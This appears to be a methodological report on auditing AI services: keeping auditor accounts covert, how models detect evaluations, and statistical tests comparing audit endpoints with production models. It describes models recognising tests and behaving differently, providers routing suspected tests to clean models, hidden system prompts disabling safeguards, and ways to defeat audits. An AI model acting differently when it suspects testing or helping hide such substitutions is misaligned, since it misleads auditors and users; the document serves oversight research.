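Covert testing and embedded evaluation would work well together. A colleague outside the company could send questions from an undeclared account, and the embedded evaluator could later look up which build and system prompt were used to produce the answers. The lookup would reveal the account to the company, so the evaluator should wait until the colleague has finished collecting answers.

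## Keeping auditor accounts indistinguishable from ordinary users

An undeclared account is useful as a second source only while the developer mistakes it for an ordinary customer's. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that anonymising the auditor makes identification harder, but not impossible. The developer might recognise the account or the questions sent through it, and the model might detect from the conversation alone that it is being tested.

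### Recognition by account

AI companies already know how to link accounts, because they need to catch fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company traced accounts that it says Chinese competitors used to copy Claude. Anthropic matched internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical details sent with each question. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, which made over 150,000 exchanges, also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Five graduate students auditing a model would leave most of these traces too if they opened their accounts on the same afternoon, over the same university network and with the same grant's credit card.

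Special accounts for academics are a poor choice for anonymous auditing because they reveal the auditor's occupation to the provider and may not provide the same service that the public gets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic responded to the attacks by strengthening verification for accounts it considers high-risk, including educational and research accounts.

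An audit leaves much weaker traces if different people use their own accounts at home and pay for them as usual. That takes more money and organisation, and 40 people make more mistakes than one script. Spreading the questions over several weeks makes the timing look more natural, but the service may change in the meantime, so the first and last answers may come from different systems.

### Recognition by the questions

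A developer can look for auditors by comparing incoming questions with published benchmarks, checking whether many accounts ask the same question, or flagging topics that few customers raise. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless alone, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a distillation campaign.

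Auditors can avoid benchmark questions by writing their own and keeping them private. Private questions have no published scores, but this matters little when auditors can compare the production service's answers with the audit endpoint's.

Repetition is harder to give up, because auditors repeat questions to learn how much honest answers vary. They can reword each repeat, but then some of the variation comes from the wording. Asking 200 questions twice usually gives a better estimate of the average difference between two endpoints than asking 20 questions 20 times, and it looks more like ordinary use.

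The auditor's suspicion may determine which topic to ask about. To find out whether a chatbot favours one accounting firm, the auditor has to ask it about accounting, but a clinic manager who asks about nothing else for three weeks looks unusual. Asking for recipes and help with difficult emails in between makes the account look more ordinary. These extra requests take time and count towards message limits, but the auditor can compare those answers as well.

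### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

In June 2026 *WIRED* reported that hundreds of contractors working for Meta had posed as teenagers on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The firm Covalen managed the project, known internally as Cannes, which was still active on April 21, 2026, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors opened accounts that listed ages under 18, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. Many were written as if by a child in crisis, such as a girl asking how to hide an eating disorder from her parents.

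The contractors' accounts were poorly disguised. Mint's *Meta asked contractors to pose as teens to test ChatGPT, Gemini* describes a spreadsheet of dummy profiles with throwaway Gmail and Outlook addresses and a shared password. Yet Constantin writes that none of the three companies knew about the testing.

This suggests that a much smaller audit could stay hidden. An audit of 1,200 prompts would probably catch a developer altering 2 percent of its answers, and the round of 45,000 prompts was about 37 times that size. But the companies had no particular reason to look for Meta, and they may have blocked some of the accounts without learning who was behind them. A developer that expects an audit and has something to hide would search much harder for the auditor's accounts.

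According to Mint, Character.AI told *WIRED* that it had not authorised the tests and that they breached its terms. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google had not authorised the tests either, but it reviewed sample prompts from *WIRED* and said Gemini appeared to have followed its safety policies.

A company that obtains an auditor's prompts can search its logs for the accounts that sent them. An auditor who keeps the prompts, account names and passwords in the same file could therefore lose the whole study through one leak.

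### Recognition by the model

Even if the developer suspects nothing, the model may recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether each one came from an evaluation. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

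Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which remains untested. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so some apparent test recognition may be a reaction to writing style.

Common clues that a model is being tested include multiple-choice questions, other rigid formats, and questions it remembers from well-known benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on context. Rewriting an exam question as a casual message may therefore work less well on the large models that auditors most want to test.

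A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in format, but an auditor can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. However, OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Auditors should therefore try to make their questions hard to recognise, but an answer to a recognisable question isn't necessarily false.

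### Prompts from real use

The best evidence for using real prompts comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

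The researchers then cut real conversations off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.2 write a new answer. It labelled the resulting conversations as tests at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real conversations, or at most about 14 percent of the time.

If a dishonest developer used such a classifier to send every suspected test to a clean model, an auditor using traditional test questions would reach the clean model about 99 percent of the time. An auditor using prompts from real use would reach the public's model at least 86 percent of the time. False alarms would matter little to the developer, since they would send only about 5 percent of real conversations to the clean model, many of them homework or users trying out the model. A live filter would probably be less accurate because it would have to decide before the model answered, whereas GPT-5.2 was given whole transcripts.

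Outsiders without access to OpenAI's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats released without their names. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the results predicted the models' rates of misbehavior in production to within roughly a factor of three. Outsiders can't verify this, because OpenAI measured the production rates on private data.

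WildChat is much less useful for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with such work. The conversations are also old and mostly short, and because they are public, they may be in models' training data. An auditor using a chat app can't insert another model's earlier answers, so the users' opening messages are the easiest part to reuse.

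Realistic tests of agents need realistic files and tools. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the results of tool calls, then had a GPT-5.4-based judge compare a real session with an imitated one and pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent once the imitating model had the original session, the matching code and past tool results, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

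Real prompts also rarely touch on the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. An auditor can edit a real message about choosing software so that it asks about accounting firms, but every edit risks making the message look more like a test.

Clues that a request is a test can also come from the environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's staff working with the programming assistant Claude Code to separate these clues from those in the task itself. The distinction matters when an auditor compares two endpoints, because the same question may look like ordinary use in the app but like a test on an audit endpoint that lacks the usual system prompt and search tool.

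### Choosing the accounts

| Choice | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free, paid or business plan | Differences in models, filters and limits | A separate sample for each plan |
| Country | Effects of local rules, languages and rollouts | A partner in each country |
| App or API | What people see in the app, or what other firms build on | Findings about one may not apply to the other |
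| New or long-used | Effects of the account's history | Months of preparation, or recruiting existing users |
| Memory on or off | Effects of notes from earlier chats | With memory on, earlier questions can change later answers |

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three plans in four countries, each tested through the app and the API, with new and old accounts and with memory on and off, make 96 combinations, or 19,200 prompts at 200 per combination. An auditor could instead start from one typical account and change one feature at a time, which needs only nine combinations and 1,800 prompts. This would miss a loyalty that appears only in a particular combination, such as free users in one country, so it is worth adding a few combinations at random.

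Which account is typical depends on the claim under test. A free app account with default settings is a sensible starting point for testing a claim about the general public. GAO's paid accounts suited a question about paying customers in the United States. If the auditor suspects that a model serves a foreign government, they should include accounts in the countries where that government has the most to gain.

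Switching off memory lets the auditor repeat a conversation without earlier ones affecting it. An account with memory on is closer to what many customers use, but after 50 questions about accounting firms, the model may infer from the stored notes that it is in a study.

### Recruiting real customers

Existing customers can provide much better cover than invented ones. A volunteer who has used a chatbot for two years has a real name, an ordinary payment record and a long history of unrelated questions, and nobody has to lie on a registration form. The volunteers should type the questions themselves rather than share their logins.

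Volunteers' account histories are also a source of error. If the app remembers that one volunteer is an accountant, it may recommend different software to her than to a florist. The auditor can ask volunteers to switch memory off for part of the study, or assign questions at random so that these differences average out. Volunteers must also know what they are agreeing to, including the risk of losing an account they may depend on.

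To test the API, the auditor can ask a business that already builds on the model to send test questions among its normal requests. The business can use its own account, so it doesn't have to hand over its key. But its contract may forbid benchmarking, and it may not want to anger its supplier. Findings from a large customer with its own settings may also not apply to smaller customers.

### Declaring half of the accounts

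An auditor can test whether secrecy matters by disclosing some of the audit accounts to the developer. Suppose 40 volunteers form 20 pairs, matched by plan, country, account age and memory setting. For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin to choose one account and tells the developer that it belongs to an audit, but doesn't disclose the other. Both accounts then send matched prompts. The volunteers shouldn't know whether their own account was disclosed, because that could affect how they carry out the task.

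The declared and undeclared accounts should not send identical prompts, or the developer could search its logs for the declared accounts' questions and find the undeclared accounts that also asked them. The auditor can write two versions of each question and assign them at random to the two kinds of account. It also helps if the undeclared accounts go first each day, so that the developer has not yet seen the matching questions when it answers. A trial round in the same order, before any account is declared, would show whether the order itself affects the answers.

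The test could compare how often each account gets a recommendation for a particular accounting firm. If the declaration has no effect, either account in a pair is equally likely to get more of them. With five pairs, the difference would be in the same direction in all five by chance one time in 16, which is too often for the usual 5 percent limit. With six pairs, the chance is one in 32, so the test needs at least six pairs, no matter how many questions each account sends.

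Suppose ordinary customers receive the recommendation in 10 percent of answers and known auditors in 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs about 430 answers from each group, or 22 from each of 20 accounts per group, if the answers are independent. If answers to the same account have a correlation of 0.05, the number needed roughly doubles, and the auditor should recruit more accounts.

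The auditor will see a smaller difference if the developer recognises some of the undeclared accounts:

observed difference = d(1 − r)

where d is the difference in how the developer treats known auditors and ordinary customers, and r is the share of undeclared accounts it recognises. If it recognises half, the difference of five percentage points shrinks to 2.5, and the auditor needs about 1,470 answers from each half.

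If results from the declared and undeclared halves of the accounts clearly differ, the declaration changed how the service treated the declared accounts, and at least some undeclared accounts went unrecognized. The reason may be innocent, since a company might give known researchers looser filters. The auditor should ask the developer beforehand not to change the declared accounts' settings and to disclose any exceptions.

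A null result is harder to interpret, because it cannot prove that the undeclared accounts stayed secret or that the service is honest. If the recommendation appears in 10 percent of the 430 answers in each half, the true difference could still be about four percentage points in either direction. If the developer recognised all the undeclared accounts, r is 1 and the expected difference is zero however many questions the auditor asks. The halves would also match if the model recognised the questions as tests, or if the developer doctored only the audit endpoint.

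Similar answers to declared and undeclared auditor accounts are better evidence of equal treatment when there are independent reasons to think the undeclared accounts stayed secret. The auditor could add a third group of customers, recruited by another organisation and asking different questions on the same topics. A developer that had identified the undeclared accounts by their resemblance to the declared ones would need another way to identify this group. If all three groups got similar answers, the developer probably does not treat named auditors very differently in production, at least on those topics.

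### Deception and the load on services

The amount of deception in an undeclared test depends on its design. A tester who registers truthfully and asks about accounting software without saying why tells no lie, whereas Meta's contractors lied by claiming to be children in danger.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts for *WIRED*. According to Mint, she said that the project's scale and lack of disclosure set it apart from publicly known safety benchmarks, and that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Meta called the testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it doesn't train its models on such material. The documents *WIRED* reviewed did not show what Meta did with the answers.

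Chowdhury's criticism is weaker against an independent auditor with no competing product. Disclosing the accounts in advance would spoil the test, but the auditor can file the plan with a third party beforehand, then inform the developer and publish the method afterwards.

False emergencies can also harm people. Company staff may spend time on an invented suicidal teenager when a real one needs help. Testers are at risk as well. A former Meta contractor told *WIRED* of seeing "a lot of things I wish I hadn't", and workers feared that the chatbots' replies might leave them in possession of illegal sexual material involving minors. If a safety test requires such prompts, the testers should have support and the right to refuse.

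The load on the service is usually small. The 40 volunteers would ask 22 questions each, and paying customers cover at least some of the cost. Long programming tasks use far more computing power than chats, so auditors should set a limit in advance, particularly on free or flat-rate plans. If many groups ran such tests, developers could reasonably complain about the combined cost and the extra false alarms in their fraud detection. Auditors could reduce both by sharing the answers they collect, but developers could more easily recognise a shared set of questions.

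## Statistical tests of whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor who sends the same prompt to the audit endpoint and the production service will often get two different answers even if both run the same model, because models generate text partly at random. The answers can still differ with the randomness switched off. Cai and colleagues ran the same two open-weight models on 100 prompts through several API services and on their own computers, always selecting the most likely next word, and the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones. They attributed this to the way graphics chips calculate and to differences in the providers' software.

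Counting mismatched pairs of answers, as in the two-source audit described earlier, works when a question has a few possible answers. With free text, nearly every pair would be a mismatch even if both endpoints served the same model. Auditors therefore collect many answers from each endpoint and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability for each possible answer.

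### One prompt by hand

Suppose an auditor asks each endpoint six times which of three accounting programs, A, B or C, a small clinic should buy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit endpoint | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production service | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The production service recommends B more often, but with only six answers, the difference could be due to chance. A permutation test measures how likely chance alone is to produce a difference this large.

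The auditor first needs a measure of how similar the two sets are, such as the number of matching pairs between them. The audit endpoint's five As each match the production service's one A, and its one B matches the service's four Bs, so 9 of the 36 possible pairs match.

If the endpoints are identical, it doesn't matter which of them gave which answer. The auditor can put all 12 answers in one pile, divide them into two groups of six in every possible way, and count the matching pairs each time. There are 924 ways. An even division, with three As and three Bs in one group, gives 15 matches. To get nine or fewer, one of the groups must contain one of these combinations:

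- six As, which gives no matches and can happen in one way
- five As and the C, which gives five matches and can happen in six ways
- five As and one B, which gives nine matches and can happen in 30 ways

That makes 37 ways, which doubles to 74 because either group can have most of the As. The p-value, the probability that identical endpoints would produce a difference at least this large, is 74/924, or 8 percent. This is above the usual 5 percent limit.

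The auditor can't conclude from this that the endpoints match, because six answers from each are too few to tell. With 12 answers from each in the same proportions, the p-value would have been 0.5 percent.

A larger test has too many possible divisions of the answers to list, so a computer tries perhaps 1,000 at random. If the test uses several prompts, the computer shuffles the answers to each prompt separately.

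### Comparing two samples of text

The usual method for longer answers comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Instead of counting exact matches, they use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token or character, so "cat" and "car" score two. From these scores they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

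MMD = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero on average. If they don't, answers usually resemble others from the same endpoint more than those from the other endpoint, and the MMD is positive. Shuffling the answers, as in the example, shows how large the MMD could be by chance.

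This kernel is crude because it compares only how often each token appears at each position, so two models could combine tokens differently and still have an MMD of zero. But on the same prompts, it detected a Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight 93 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for exact matching.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected ten answers per prompt from each side. With these 250 answers per side, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent. The differences tested were compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. False alarms occurred in 4 to 7 percent of comparisons between identical models, close to the intended 5 percent.

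Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit compression in 79 percent of trials with Llama-3 8B, but in only 8 percent with the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. It also lost power when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which auditors usually have to do because many services return only text. With characters, the detection rate for the 4-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 93 to 38 percent, but taking 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to nearly 100 percent.

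In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including all four at Amazon Bedrock and all four at Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test does not mean that the service is worse. One of the 11, Llama-3.1 8B at Fireworks AI, failed on programming prompts but solved 68 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent for the full-precision reference. The test can also miss compression, and it almost never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B. All four endpoints at Together AI passed, although the company said it used quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

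### Ranking one answer per prompt

Asking the same question ten times can reveal an auditor. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. In return, the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model's weights. The test has five steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts from WildChat, the collection of real conversations, to the service.
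2. The auditor runs the genuine model 100 times on each prompt.
3. A program scores every answer by how unusual its tokens are. It looks up each token's place in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages the results.
4. The service's answer gets a rank among the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
5. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

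If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the local answers, so the ranks should be spread evenly. The ranks tend to bunch together if the service runs a different model. The auditor measures this unevenness with the standard Cramér–von Mises test.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of the requests to a substitute model, and averaged the rank test's power over that range. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was 39 to 64 percent, compared with 21 to 63 percent for the MMD test with the same number of requests. Neither test worked well against 8-bit copies, where the rank test averaged 5 to 13 percent.

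It did much better, at 86 to 90 percent, when the weights were genuine but the provider had added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This is encouraging for detecting disloyal system prompts, although an instruction to favour one accounting firm would change far fewer answers.

When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine model on a different type of graphics chip, the rank test raised a false alarm 6 to 9 percent of the time. The MMD test did worse on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, which it flagged in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, shifting every character by one position. With the space restored, the test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials. Auditors should correct such formatting differences before comparing outputs.

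Both tests concern the whole distribution of answers, as *DiFR* (2025) points out, so neither can show which model wrote a particular answer.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

Honest providers run the same model at different temperatures, with different default system prompts, and with penalties that discourage repetition. A test that compares a service with one reference configuration may mistake any of these differences for substitution of another model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the company TokenRhythm Technologies try to distinguish configuration differences from substitution. Their test requires the genuine model's weights.

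Their idea is that a setting shifts all the answers a little, while a provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few answers that look very odd. The auditor sends each of 200 prompts once and calculates for every answer

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

where surprisal measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the genuine model, and the other two quantities describe what that model's own answers would typically score. The auditor then finds the one temperature at which the z-scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the overall shift. Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose z-score is still above 3.

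Some answers from the genuine model also score above 3, so the auditor needs a threshold. Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and found, for each, the number of answers scoring above 3 that audits of the genuine model exceed at most 5 percent of the time. They used the highest of these numbers as the threshold, which was seven for short answers from the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B. The auditor then flags the service only if at least eight of the 200 answers score above 3. If a provider substitutes 10 percent of the answers, about 20 come from the other model.

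The researchers tried the test on 26 ordinary commercial endpoints that they considered honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing in real answers from other models. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the median power across 16 set-ups was 99 percent. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same Qwen model. In short answers, the test detected one provider's copy of it 33 percent of the time, and 62 percent with 400 requests. In long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

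Mei and colleagues report that the two older tests never detected 10 percent substitution under the same conditions. The comparison favours their method, because they raised the older tests' thresholds to cover every legitimate configuration, though neither test was designed to work that way. But an auditor of a real service has to allow for unknown settings in some way.

The test fails when its list of legitimate configurations omits the one an endpoint actually uses. Qwen's developer applies a repetition penalty on its own endpoint, and the test flagged that endpoint in 27 percent of audits when the list included no such penalties. Almost every chat app has its own system prompt, and the test also flagged a host that openly adds one in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

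| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the service | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers from both endpoints | 250 | Median of 77 percent against compression and watermarks | 4–7 percent |
| Rank-based | Genuine weights | 100 | 39–64 percent against 4-bit copies, averaged over all substitution rates | 6–9 percent |
| API-TAIL | Genuine weights | 200 | Median of 99 percent against 10 percent substitution with other models | Up to 6.9 percent |

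The power figures are not directly comparable, because each refers to a different kind of substitution.

### How providers can defeat the tests

Cai and colleagues examined four ways for a dishonest provider to escape detection. The simplest is to compress the model slightly. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also differed little. For example, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8 percent. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help either, since its answer rarely reveals how much it has been compressed.

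A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20 percent of answers from an 8-bit model with 80 percent from the original, the MMD test detected the mixture about as often as it raised a false alarm. This happens because the MMD is a squared distance, so substituting 20 percent of the answers produces only 4 percent of the MMD that substituting all of them would, and substituting 10 percent produces only 1 percent.

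A provider that recognises benchmark questions can send them to the genuine model or return stored answers, but the rank-based test and API-TAIL both work with unpublished prompts that look like ordinary use.

An auditor who has the genuine weights can compare the token probabilities that a service reports with those the weights produce for the same text. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check because it can reveal even slight compression, although the probabilities vary a little between types of hardware. But a provider can withhold the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI reported them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic reported none. A provider could also return genuine probabilities only when it suspects an audit.

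Long conversations also complicate testing, because a model tends to continue in the style of the text already there. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a dishonest service could hide a switch to another model by making it late in a conversation and keeping the genuine model's earlier answers in the conversation history. Testers can address this by giving the reference endpoint the same history. A rank test that did so detected 81 percent of switches between closed models, with false alarms in 5.6 percent of conversations with no switch.

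### Closed models

Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so they can't run the rank-based test or API-TAIL on their own computers. They have to compare answers from the audit endpoint with answers from an ordinary account instead.

The developer could allow a stronger comparison by having the audit endpoint return probabilities for any text the auditor submits. The auditor could then submit the production service's answers and score them as API-TAIL does. The endpoint would have to return probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary, because API-TAIL's power on long Qwen answers fell from 69 to 8 percent when it had only the 20 most likely tokens. The auditor should finish collecting production answers before submitting any, because the submitted text could reveal the undeclared accounts to the developer.

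Several newer tests need only the endpoints' answers. They were designed to check relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models, and they treat the developer's official API as the trustworthy reference. *KBF* uses numerical facts so obscure that a model barely knows them. The auditor asks the reference endpoint thousands of questions about these facts, keeps the ones it answers the same way every time, including those it always gets wrong, and counts how often the relay's answers differ. The test detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with identical models, though 16 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent. In simulations where the relay substituted another model on 15 percent of requests, the test detected it 95 percent of the time. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

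Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler prompts, such as asking for a random number, letter or colour. Models have strong and distinctive preferences in their answers. Five prompts and 250 requests were usually enough to tell 16 models apart, for less than five cents. Changing only the configuration could also make an endpoint fail the test, and Miao and colleagues stress that the test cannot show whether the cause was a different model or another change, such as an added search tool.

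These fingerprints are good at showing that a service runs an entirely different model, but much less suited to finding a secret loyalty. The obscure-fact test raised no false alarms when its designers varied the system prompt and other settings, which is useful for identifying the model. But a system prompt that favours one accounting firm probably wouldn't change the model's recall of obscure numbers, and a little extra training might not either. Zhu and colleagues make a similar objection to fingerprints in general, because they are designed to survive such changes. An auditor looking for a loyalty also needs to compare ordinary answers on the topics where it might appear.

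An endpoint's answers depend heavily on its configuration, which the auditor can either reproduce or allow for. To reproduce it, the auditor asks the developer for an audit endpoint with the app's system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and switches off memory in the undeclared account. Wang and colleagues found that unofficial copies of system prompts are a poor substitute for the real ones.

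To allow for different configurations, the auditor can use a rule from Gao and colleagues, who accepted a Llama endpoint if it matched the released weights at either of two levels of precision. For example, an auditor of a chatbot could sample the audit endpoint with and without web search, and flag the app only if it differs significantly from both. If one of these is the app's real configuration, the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent. But every added configuration gives a dishonest service another chance to pass, so the auditor should fix the list of configurations in advance and not let the developer extend it after seeing the results.

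### How many prompts an audit needs

If the production service runs an entirely different model, 250 answers from each endpoint are usually enough to detect it. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Gao and colleagues distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B about three-quarters of the time with ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They needed 50 answers per prompt, or 1,250 from each endpoint, to detect 8-bit compression of Llama-3 8B in 96 percent of tests.

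The MMD test needs far more answers to detect partial substitution than full substitution. At 10 percent substitution, the MMD shrinks to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, while its random noise falls only in inverse proportion to the number of answers per prompt. An auditor who needed 250 answers to detect full substitution would therefore need roughly 25,000. API-TAIL is designed to detect individual odd answers and needs only a few hundred, so it would be very useful here if developers gave auditors the necessary probabilities.

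None of these studies compared a developer's audit endpoint with its own chat app, so an auditor should start with a pilot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a pilot to estimate how hard a substitution will be to detect, then sets the number of queries accordingly. For a closed chatbot, 50 prompts with ten answers each would be a reasonable start. The auditor would send 500 queries to the app and 1,000 to the audit endpoint, so that two sets of 500 endpoint answers can be compared with each other to measure the false-alarm rate. At the pace Wang and colleagues used, one account could finish the app's 500 queries in a little over nine hours.

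The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. If the service differs only on accounting and only five of the 50 prompts concern it, the other 45 mostly add noise. The auditor can also test the suspect topic separately, provided they decide to do so beforehand. They then need a significance threshold of 2.5 percent for each of the two tests, one on all the prompts and one on the topic, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5 percent.

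Auditors who repeat the test also need a stricter limit on the false-alarm rate of each test. With monthly tests at a 5 percent rate, an honest developer has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At 1 percent, the limit Gao and colleagues used for commercial endpoints, the chance is 11 percent.

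## Deciding what a mismatch means

When a test shows that an audit endpoint and the production service answer differently, the auditor has to find out why. The developer may have substituted another model, but a faulty server, a new system prompt or a half-finished update can produce the same result. The developer probably knows the cause or can find it, but if the auditor asks before properly documenting the difference, the developer could remove it by repairing a fault or restoring the audited version.

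### The order of checks

An auditor should therefore take these steps in order:

1. Save the evidence outside the platform, including the raw data that the service sends to the browser, which sometimes names the model that answered.
2. Repeat the comparison in new conversations, with new prompts on the same topics.
3. Send the same prompts to two ordinary accounts and count how often their answers disagree. This is the normal disagreement.
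4. Swap accounts, regions and times of day, changing one at a time, to see what the difference depends on.
5. Ask the developer for the configuration it declares for the production service, and run the audit endpoint with it.
6. Put the finding to the developer.

Repetition matters because an auditor who looks at many topics will notice the ones where chance has exaggerated the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on harmful medical advice and tested seven traits in a preliminary run. The share of well-behaved answers on one trait, self-interest, fell by about 18 percentage points in that run, but by 12 points when he wrote new questions about it.

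If account A gives odd answers and account B doesn't, the best swap is to give each account the other's prompts. If the odd answers stay with account A, the cause may be its plan, its history or the server that handles it. If they move to account B, the prompts are the cause. Two accounts are rarely enough, because customers on the same plan may get different models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests candidate models on a small number of users before launch.

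The auditor should request the configuration for several months and every kind of setting, so that the request doesn't reveal what the auditor has found. When the auditor presents the finding, it helps to hand over the dates and only half of the prompts. A true explanation should also account for the withheld half. For example, if the developer says the app searches the web and the audit endpoint doesn't, switching search on at the audit endpoint should bring disagreement on the withheld prompts down to the normal level.

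### A difference of nine points

Suppose two ordinary accounts disagree on 24 of 400 prompts, or 6 percent, while the audit endpoint and an ordinary account disagree on 60 of another 400, or 15 percent. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor calculates

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of disagreement, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the rate for all 800 prompts together. Here p is 84/800, or 10.5 percent, so the denominator is 2.17 percentage points and z is about 4.2. If both pairs really disagreed equally often, a gap this wide would occur about once in 30,000 tests. The true gap is probably between 5 and 13 points.

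The calculation assumes that the two sets of prompts are equally likely to produce varying answers, so the auditor should divide the 800 prompts between the two comparisons at random. It also assumes that the prompts are independent. If each set consisted of 80 questions worded five ways, and disagreements on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, z would drop to about 3.1.

The difference is real, but its cause is unknown. The value of z would be the same whether the developer altered about 10 percent of its audit answers, a search tool changed one answer in ten, or a router sent certain questions to a smaller model.

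The 6 percent is evidence against one innocent cause, random faults in the production service. If a tenth of that service's answers went wrong at random, two ordinary accounts would disagree with each other more often than either did with the audit endpoint, because both accounts' errors would add to the disagreement. The 6 percent doesn't rule out random faults on the audit endpoint or faults that occurred during only one of the comparisons.

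### Faults, updates and a hidden switch

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes unintended differences. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Changes on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error far more common, and during the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

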